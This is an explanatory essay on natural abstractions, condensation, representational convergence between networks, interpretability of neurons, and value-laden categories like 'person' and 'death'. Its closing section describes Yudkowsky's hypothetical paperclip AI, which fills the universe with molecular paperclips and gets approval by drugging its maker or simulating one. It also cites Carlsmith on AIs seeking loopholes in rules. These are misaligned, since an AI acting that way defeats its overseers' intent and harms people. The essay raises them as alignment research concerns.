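Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different concepts. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. She can be if hers is natural, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator.

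No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. X₁ is trivially a mediator, because once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Bob might therefore use X₁ as his latent, remembering every detail of the first part, or he might use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

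The Bob who memorises X₁ also shows how weak the guarantee is. If his latent is a list of the velocities of all the molecules in one chunk of gas, the temperature is a function of that latent, even though Bob may never have calculated it. When we ask whether an AI has a concept, we usually want to know whether some part of the AI tracks what the concept refers to, but the theorem establishes only that the AI contains the information.

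A mind with limited memory can't keep such lists. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that systems that must compress their knowledge will often represent natural latents, since these are the smallest mediators. They also expect systems with unreliable inputs to track natural latents, because a redundant quantity is still available when one source fails. Both arguments are plausible, but they are intuitions about what learning favours and are not part of the theorem.

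### Two thousand coin flips

In the approximate version of the theorem, either condition may fail by a small amount, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, then someone who knows M has at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about R, on average.

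They work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result from the first batch is only approximately redundant, since Carol can read it from the first batch but has to guess it from the second.

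Her guess is safe unless the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of the possible biases, the first majority is close to a toss-up given the second batch. A toss-up has one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem therefore guarantees that for someone who knows the bias, the uncertainty about the first majority is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is about three times too high here, but it is still small enough to be useful.

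The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If 700 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, about 700 of the next 1,000 probably will be too, but the majority records only that heads were more common. The batches share nearly four bits of information, and the majority captures less than one bit of that. The bias itself does better, though not perfectly, because a thousand flips can't determine it to ten decimal places. If we round it to the nearest tenth, each batch still carries a little information about the other that the rounded bias leaves out.

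The proven error bound gets worse as we divide the observations into more parts, so for a die rolled a thousand times, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two parts of 500 instead of a thousand parts of one.

### Who chooses the parts?

All of these results start from a division of the world into X₁ and X₂, and a different division can give a different answer. Chan and colleagues describe two particles on a line that are either both to the right of zero or both to the left. You can work out the side from the position of either particle, so the side is redundant. But physicists could also describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. You can't work out the side from the distance, so under this description the side is no longer redundant. Goodman made much the same point about words when he showed that "green" looks complicated if you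 start from "grue" and "bleen".

Wentworth replies that physics provides the right division. Causes act locally, so we should divide the world into patches of space and time. An evolved creature's senses match this division, since they don't deliver mixtures of five distant patches. We can describe the inside of each patch however we like, because relabelling the states of X₁ doesn't affect either condition.

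This rules out the more contrived divisions, but perhaps not all the troublesome ones. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it is reasonable, but it mixes patches that are far apart. Small relabellings of overlapping patches can also add up to a large one. For gases and gears, Wentworth's answer seems good enough to use in measuring real systems. It is harder to say what the patches should be for money, which exists partly in people's expectations, or for a language model, which receives information about the world as a stream of text.

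### A translation that nobody can carry out

Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's even if nobody can compute that function. As an extreme case, Chan and colleagues mention one-way permutations, which scramble a message easily but are practically impossible to undo. If Bob's latent were the temperature scrambled this way, it would contain exactly the same information as the temperature and every condition in the theorem would hold, but Alice would still be unable to use it.

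Training is unlikely to encrypt a network's concepts, but it could still leave them in a form that engineers can't recognise or extract with a reasonable amount of work. Information theory doesn't distinguish between easy and hard extraction. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023 and said the problem was already his main focus. His 2025 update still lists the question of which representations are natural as unsolved.

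### One latent or many concepts?

The theorem does not divide a natural latent into separate concepts. The speed and temperature of a gear are both redundant, so the natural latent over two patches of the gear includes both. We could describe this latent by the speed and the temperature, or by the speed and some weighted sum of the two. We can calculate either description from the other, so the mathematics gives no reason to treat temperature as a better concept than the weighted sum.

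Green and grue are in the same position. Suppose two inspectors each record whether a stone is green or blue, and whether anyone observed it before the year 3000. The latent their records share has four values. We can sort these by "green or blue" and "before or after", or by "grue or bleen" and "before or after", and neither sorting is more natural by Wentworth and Lorell's definition. So the theorem shows that speakers of the two languages can translate for each other if they already make the same predictions, but it doesn't explain why anyone should predict that emeralds will be green.

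Chan and colleagues also note that nobody had yet proved that natural abstractions are much smaller than the systems they summarise, or that training or evolution will produce minds that use them. Wentworth largely accepted this and said he had once been overexcited about how much he had proved. There had also been an attempt to prove that the fine detail follows a simple statistical form once you know the abstraction. Wentworth told the reviewers that this proof was incorrect and that he thought there was an 80% chance the whole statement was false.

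They also wanted more experiments, since Wentworth himself regards the hypothesis as mainly a claim about the real world. He defended his informal style by arguing that rigour is wasted on definitions that may have to change. The 2025 paper addresses part of the criticism with exact statements, full proofs and error bounds for finite systems, but it still has no theorem about what training produces. Some alignment researchers have been harsher and consider the technical ideas oversold.

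### Alice and Bob already agree

For AI, the assumption that both agents make the same predictions may be the hardest to satisfy. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two parts, so Alice and Bob can disagree about everything else. But people hope that advanced AI will predict many things better than we do. If an AI found signs of disease that no doctor had noticed in a scan, its probabilities would differ from the doctors' for the very things we want it to have concepts of. The theorem assumes that the agents' predictions agree exactly, and its error bounds cover only small failures of mediation and redundancy.

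Physics sometimes explains why different observers would agree. No observer can predict the motion of a gas's molecules for long, so human and superhuman observers who know the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules will have nearly the same expectations about it. No similar argument applies to illnesses or friendships, where a better observer could keep finding new things to predict.

Agreement on familiar cases also doesn't guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones. In the toy factory that makes no red cubes or green balls, colour and shape share an exact natural latent: whether the object is a red ball. Two learners who know the factory's output perfectly can both recover this latent, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to classify a red cube the same way.

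### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has similar aims but starts from the problem of how to organise information so that it is easy to use. Abram Demski's 2025 introduction, *Condensation*, describes an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The only quantity to minimise is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

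Suppose that visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Each subject needs 10 pages of its own, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations. There are three obvious ways to arrange the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluid mechanics | For population dynamics | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One complete notebook per subject | 30 | 30 | 40 + 20 repeated = 60 |
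| A shared notebook and two short ones | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The last arrangement is the only one in which the clerk never has to fetch an unnecessary page. In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables, the notebooks become latents, and the number of pages becomes entropy, the standard measure of information in bits. A condensation is perfect if, for every possible set of questions, the latents the clerk fetches contain exactly as much information as the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond closely. Given a latent in one and all the more widely shared latents above it, you can calculate the matching collection in the other. He also proved a version for imperfect condensations, in which some information leaks into neighbouring latents.

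*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones can fit the data perfectly well, but it scores badly on most sets of questions because information about any one point depends on many others. A model with separate latents for the shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster scores much better. Its score isn't perfect, because a single point reveals the centre of its cluster only approximately.

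They also relate the two theories. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation, with double the error. Conversely, all the condensation latents that contribute to more than one variable together form a weak natural latent, which you can recover even if you leave out any one of the variables. This is a full natural latent when the variables have no further structure that only some of them share. Wentworth and Lorell's result that natural latents translate into one another is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

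Condensation thus partly solves the problem of dividing a latent into separate concepts. The 36 points have one latent for the shape and others for the centres, instead of a single latent for all the shared information. But condensation separates latents only by which variables they contribute to. A gear's speed and temperature both contribute to every patch of the gear, so condensation puts them in the same latent and doesn't explain why we treat them as two concepts.

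According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather explain how minds come to share concepts without supposing that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which only one set of latents is correct, apart from relabelling.

Some data cannot be condensed well by any arrangement of notebooks. One example consists of a one-bit message that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random one-bit key, and a coded bit that records whether the message and key match. Any two of these bits determine the third, but no single bit reveals anything about another. There is therefore no useful natural latent, and no notebook can usefully serve two questions. A visitor who asks for all three bits gets three one-bit notebooks, although two bits would have been enough.

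Demski has other reservations. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of thinking about it, so it has the same difficulty with scrambled concepts as natural latents do. The rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag is also hard to justify, except that the theorems depend on it. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he describes a problem with a version of the theory that uses strings of symbols instead of probabilities. Recording one coin flip takes a whole symbol, 0 or 1, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. A notebook about the coin's bias therefore saves no space when visitors ask about single flips, and the theory fails to identify the bias as a useful concept. Grouping the flips solves this, but then someone has to choose the groups. Demski suggests using shorter symbols for likelier events, though he hasn't worked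 out the details.

### Concepts that match only loosely

Perfect condensations are rare, so *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) looks for weaker conditions that still make two minds' concepts correspond. Its main proposal, almost perfect condensation, requires among other things that you can nearly determine each latent from any large enough sample of the observations it contributes to. In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice from a collection of biased dice. You can't learn much about any die from a single sum, but with enough sums you can work out the bias of each.

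If each latent also contributes to a clearly distinct set of observations, Eisenstat expects the concepts of any two good modellers to match one-to-one. Otherwise, he expects only that a small number of one modeller's latents together determine each latent of the other. He describes these results informally and says he can prove theorems like them. A follow-up, *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, tries to connect the new conditions to the original measure of cost.

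He uses a random walk to show why the looser match may be the best available. A walker takes many steps, each up or down at random. One observer summarises the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another divides the walk at different points. Both models are accurate, but their latents are positions at different times. Each latent in one model can be roughly estimated from a few in the other, but none need match exactly.

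Visual scenes may raise the same difficulty. To estimate the shape of a tree, you need to look at some of its branches, so the latent for the tree isn't cleanly separate from the latents for the branches. Eisenstat also mentions a standard model of magnets near their critical temperature, where large regions of one alignment contain smaller regions of the other, which in turn contain even smaller regions. If much of the world is like this, the claim that natural abstractions are discrete is probably too strong. Two minds could then each describe everything that matters to either of them and still have few concepts that correspond one to one.

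### What Wentworth thinks is missing

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers working on these problems at between one and ten. In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the central problem so far, and says that he and Lorell have mostly moved on to looking for the next one.

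He distinguishes two ways to proceed. One is to study physical systems, as in the gas argument, and ask why certain summaries of them are so effective. Natural latents help identify which quantities belong in a summary, but they don't provide the laws that connect those quantities. For example, they might pick out the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas without yielding the gas law. There is also no good general method for filling in realistic detail from a summary.

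Wentworth also asks why so many technical descriptions, from electronic circuits to flow charts, take the form of boxes connected by lines. If every good high-level description has this form, that would be an important fact about abstraction. A commenter on the update suggests instead that people can follow only a few interacting causes at a time and don't draw diagrams of anything more complicated. A computer simulation of the molecules can reproduce methanol's freezing point of −98°C, but any diagram explaining why it isn't −96°C would have arrows going in all directions. On this view, the diagrams reflect the limits of human minds, and an AI without those limits might have no use for them.

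The other approach is to study minds directly, by training networks of different designs on real-world data and looking for structures that appear in all of them. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed. He would like a theory of how patterns in the data end up inside a network, so that researchers could use trained networks to find natural abstractions that nobody has yet identified.

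Such a theory would have to take account of how training searches for solutions. Another commenter on the update points out that ordinary training improves a network in small steps, so it can easily find a mechanism if each piece is useful as it is added. A mechanism of 1,000 pieces that does nothing until all of them are in place could take a number of steps exponential in 1,000. If the network can learn it in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the exponent falls to about 50. A concept could therefore meet every condition for a natural latent even though training would almost never find it.

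## Whether AI systems and people share categories

Researchers can test whether separately trained networks end up with the same concepts. A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that we can treat as a point in space, and inputs that the network treats alike usually end up close together. Researchers give two networks the same inputs and check whether the distances between the points are similar in both. If both networks put the same inputs close together, they group inputs in similar ways, even if their embeddings differ. Researchers can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the networks may differ in size and nothing fixes the order of their internal numbers.

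### Pictures and captions

According to Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only the shadow of an ideal reality. To measure agreement, they list each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate

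score = (number of neighbours on both lists) / k

They then average this over all the items. Identical lists give a score of 1, and unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average for a collection of n items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and data. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another, while the weak models varied much more. In another experiment, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours (the items it represents as most similar) matched those of the vision models, although most of the vision models had learned from images alone. But the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues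 leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or real disagreement.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world that consists of a series of separate events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time. The best such network gives them a similarity that equals, up to a constant,

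log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If lemons appear in 1% of scenes, yellow things in 10%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, and their similarity is log 5. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption that no other event shares. The pictures of two events then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network trained on pictures will learn the same similarities as one trained on captions.

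Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and text can express ideas that are hard to photograph, such as a belief in free speech. The result still seems to hold roughly for colours. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarities between colours from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both estimates roughly matched the similarities that people perceive.

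### Correcting the scores

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of points at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the best known. Two unrelated networks have a CKA score roughly proportional to d/n, rather than zero, where *d* is the length of the embeddings and *n* is the number of items. Larger networks tend to have longer embeddings, so they tend to score higher even when they are unrelated. The second reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 32-layer networks this way gives 1,024 chances of a high score by luck, and deeper networks give more.

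Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold, τ, that unrelated data exceed at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. A score of 0.5 falls to 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose steadily with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place things. *Representation Alignment Rests on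 Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

Even this agreement is fairly coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidates. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that most pictures shared no neighbours with their captions. With so many candidates, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure still worked. Agreement between pictures and captions also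 held steady when the nearest 1% of items counted as neighbours instead of the nearest ten.

Koepke and colleagues then wrote longer captions, in case the short ones had left out too much. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models on the broad layout of a large photo collection was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. On the full ranking of which pictures were more alike, it was only 51–58%. The researchers also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones that do better on reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision models.

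I would expect this pattern if anyone modelling our world needs the category "vehicle", but how they subdivide it depends on what they can observe.

 The agreement on broad categories is real, but it doesn't settle where their boundaries fall, and boundaries matter most in unusual cases.

A high score also does not show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. A state that responds to cows, and also to horses on dark nights, might represent "cow" or "cow or horse in the dark". In the toy factory, a network that tracks only colour and one that tracks only shape would look perfectly aligned until someone showed them a red cube. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because the probabilities of events are not a representation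 that networks could converge on. Huh and colleagues offer a candidate for such a representation, the similarities given by the logarithm above, but they derive it only for their idealised world.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Natural latents guarantee that a translation between two minds exists, but not that anyone can find it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues found one for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They gave a million short passages to one embedding model and a million different passages to another, then trained a translator called vec2vec on the two sets of points, so its training data never included the same passage in both forms. Training mainly rewarded the translator for producing points that looked, as a group, like real ones from the other model, for returning a point to its starting place when translating there and back,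 and for preserving the distances between points. In a test on one pair of models, removing any one of these rewards left the translator no better than guessing.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the closest real embedding belonged to the right text:

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, depending on the pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same source | 8,192 | 82–100% |
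| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–100% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Some pairs were easy because both models were derived from the same earlier model, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But the translator also did well on pairs derived from different models. Picking one passage out of thousands takes much more than agreement on broad categories, so this is the best evidence here that text models share fine structure. The translator did worse on text less like the training passages, and the researchers had to train several translators for each pair and keep the best.

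### Looking for single concepts

An embedding combines many concepts, so two networks' embeddings can agree without showing which concepts the networks share. To separate the concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of "features" and describes each internal state of the first network as a sum of a few of them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results than the type researchers now prefer.

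Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller autoencoders miss features that larger ones contain, and that features in the larger ones often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for Einstein can break down into features for scientists, Germany and fame. No size of autoencoder seems to give a complete list of features that can't be divided further.

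This resembles the difficulty of dividing a gear's natural latent into separate concepts. The result is weaker evidence about the networks themselves, because Paulo and Belrose kept the language model fixed and the differences between runs came from the autoencoders.

Several groups have therefore gone back to individual neurons, the units the network already has. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

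*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that such mixtures are mostly not arbitrary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities make sense given how the neuron developed in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If that holds generally, networks of different sizes may use similar categories, with larger networks dividing them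 more finely.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet a neuron can be easy to describe without matching any category people would find natural. One neuron in the paper adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

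Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages come from preliminary checks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, meaning few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 models in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So there is more to interpret in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

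### Comparing models with people

Psychologists study human concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same question to a language model and to a model that also accepts images. They collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions that predicted the answers well. People could interpret most of these dimensions, and the objects formed clusters much like those in human judgments. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. But the models relied more than people do on what an object is and less on how it looks.

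More detailed comparisons show larger differences between language models and people. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models' embeddings with results from classic psychology experiments in which people sorted items into categories and rated how typical each item was. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The embeddings formed clusters that matched the human categories fairly well, but they captured differences in typicality poorly.

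The researchers also scored each set of categories by adding a penalty for complexity to a penalty for lost detail. Using fewer, larger categories reduces complexity but loses detail. The models' clusters balanced the two more efficiently than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency in exchange for flexibility and context. That is plausible, since people use categories to act and talk as well as to store information, but the score can't show which of these purposes explains the difference.

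### Patterns that people don't see

Networks rely on some categories that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The same altered image often fools other networks too, even ones with different designs and training data, and they often give the same wrong answer. This is evidence against researchers' first assumption, that each network had memorised meaningless quirks of its training images.

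Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures until a network misclassified them, for example by identifying a dog as a cat, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures could recognise cats in unaltered ones. It must have learned from faint patterns that accompany real cats but that people don't notice. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

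Here the networks agree with one another but not with us, so agreement among networks, however strong, is not enough to show that they share our concepts.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether these patterns are natural as Quine understood the term. They don't fit our innate sense of similarity, but Quine allowed science to revise that sense, and the patterns do help with prediction. If progress on a problem like protein folding depended on such patterns, a follower of Quine would have good reason to accept them, even if no human could understand the resulting explanations.

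Buckner cautions that some useful patterns are artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light, but the camera produces it, and nobody would list it among the objects in the scene. Boyd's account suggests that we can distinguish artifacts from other patterns by asking what keeps the pattern and the category together. A pattern that comes from the texture of fur should persist when the camera changes, while one that comes from how cameras process images may not.

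People and networks may also differ less than the panda example suggests. Buckner describes an experiment in which people looked at meaningless adversarial images and guessed which labels a machine would give them. They did better than chance on most of the images. In another experiment, altered pictures fooled people who had only a short time to look.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any human by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to choosing one plan over another. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from examples and human games did not already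 account for it.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four improved. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result supports the claim that a general-purpose mind can learn abstractions it didn't start with. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the researchers had discarded any that the second network failed to learn.

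### Is it only the shared data?

Most of this convergence could come from training data that people produced. Language models learn from what people write, and vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take, with cameras designed to record the light human eyes can see. Models trained on this material would share many categories with one another and with us whether or not those categories were natural. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and drop designs that don't suit the available computer chips. If so, the convergence could disappear in a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from instruments unlike our senses.

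The objection is probably right about much of the evidence from language models. Jha and colleagues' translator, for example, connects models that all learned from large amounts of human text. But shared data can't be the whole explanation, because Buckner cites studies that found similar features at similar stages of processing in vision networks and in the brains of monkeys, which don't learn from human text. That evidence is also limited, since monkeys' eyes and brains are much like ours and the designers of these networks borrowed ideas from animal vision.

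McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network represents many concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material between the two sides. AlphaZero learned these concepts without human games and played well beyond human level. So a superhuman system can learn human concepts independently and also have others. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules, where the same few quantities matter to anyone who wants to win, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts such as "illness".

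Training an AI system on human data does not guarantee that it will learn human categories. The networks that learned patterns people can't see had trained on ordinary photographs with labels that people chose, and the vision and language models that differed on fine detail had both trained on material that people made.

AI systems beyond human level could converge on concepts that differ from ours. Huh and colleagues argue that few representations are good enough for a great many tasks. If so, very capable networks should come to resemble one another, but the argument doesn't show that they would share human concepts, which also reflect our limited memories and senses. Networks could become more like us as they approach our abilities and less like us once they pass them, and tests on models at or below human level would not reveal the later divergence.

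## Categories whose boundaries depend on values

The experiments on shared categories mostly concern things such as vehicles, birds and chess pieces, which people sort to recognise them and predict what they will do. People draw the boundaries of some other categories according to what they care about. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that "death", "person" and "happiness" are categories of this kind, and that no simple experiment would show an AI where their boundaries lie.

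### From poison to death

His argument starts with poison. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots and water are not. To tell which are poisons, you have to know what they do to a human body, not just what they look like. Roughly, a substance is fatally poisonous if taking it causes a person to enter the state we call "dead". The definition has to specify a dose, since enough water will also kill. Once we fix the dose and what counts as dead, an experiment can settle whether any substance is a poison, and people with quite different values should accept the result.

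It is hard to define what counts as dead. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. Most people would call the first poison dangerous and the second lethal, although each destroys an organ and leaves a breathing body. Yudkowsky attributes this to our caring far more about brains than about kidneys. We use the word "lethal" to decide what to avoid, so we group outcomes by how bad they are.

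This understates what prediction can do. Losing a brain changes someone's future behaviour much more than losing a kidney does, so anyone trying to predict people would distinguish the two cases. But three categories would be enough for that: people who breathe and respond, people who breathe but will never respond again, and people who have stopped breathing. Prediction doesn't determine whether the middle group belongs with the living or the dead, and Yudkowsky's argument depends only on this point.

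Yudkowsky's real-life example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped in 1990. Her husband asked the courts to let doctors remove her feeding tube, and her parents fought the request for years. She died in 2005, after doctors removed it. A laboratory could have confirmed that Schiavo had human DNA, and a psychologist that she couldn't solve a maths problem. Neither result would show whether removing the tube killed a person, unless everyone had already agreed on which facts matter. Yudkowsky objects to people on either side who treat one such fact as if it settled the question. He doesn't conclude that all answers are equally good, because he thinks people draw and improve these boundaries through moral argument.

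He thinks that the things we value for their own sake are the most extreme cases. Electrodes that permanently stimulated the pleasure centre of someone's brain might produce a state that closely resembles ordinary happiness. People who refuse to call it true happiness do so because they don't think it is worth having.

### The paperclip maker's mistake

Yudkowsky calls these "unnatural categories", but they are very different from gerrymandered ones. The category "oak or Danish teaspoon" is arbitrary but easy to apply, because a machine that could recognise oaks, teaspoons and the Danish border would hardly ever get a case wrong. "Person" is much harder to apply, though its boundary isn't arbitrary, since people can give reasons for where they draw it. Its members also have much in common, so in ordinary life it picks out almost the same things as a natural category would. Our values make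 a difference only when someone has some of the properties that usually go together but lacks others, as when Schiavo could breathe but not think. A system could therefore pass every test made up of ordinary cases and still put the boundary of "person" somewhere we would reject.

To show how this could affect an AI's goals, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants an AI to make paperclips. For most of us, "paperclip" is a fairly natural category. If a strange object might be one, we see whether it holds paper together, and we don't care much about the answer. But suppose the AI's maker values paperclips for their own sake. The maker trains the AI on examples of paperclips, with staples and glue sticks as near misses, checks that it classifies new objects correctly, and then gives it the goal of producing whatever fits the concept it has learned.

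Later the AI thinks of paperclips the size of molecules. Its maker had never thought of these, and would have agonised before deciding that they weren't real paperclips. The AI fills the universe with them. It could not have discovered its mistake by examining them, because the mistake was about what its maker would have decided.

Telling the AI to ask first, and to make only what its maker approves, doesn't remove the problem, because "ask", "the maker" and "approve" have boundary cases too. Examples include approval from a maker the AI has drugged, or from a simulated copy of the maker.

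When we use a category only to describe the world, a vague boundary does little harm as long as nothing lies near it. If the world changes, we can invent a better category. An AI pursuing a goal can create things that lie near the boundary, so its maker needs the right boundary before those things exist.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that this kind of problem is real but thinks some early writing on alignment exaggerated it. A concept needs to withstand only as much pressure as a particular AI will put on it. An AI that tries to be honest while it does some other job puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising anything tends to lead to strange cases. Carlsmith adds that limits on behaviour can produce strange cases too, since an AI that is forbidden to do one thing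 may look for the nearest thing the rule doesn't cover.

### Is there a pattern to cruelty?

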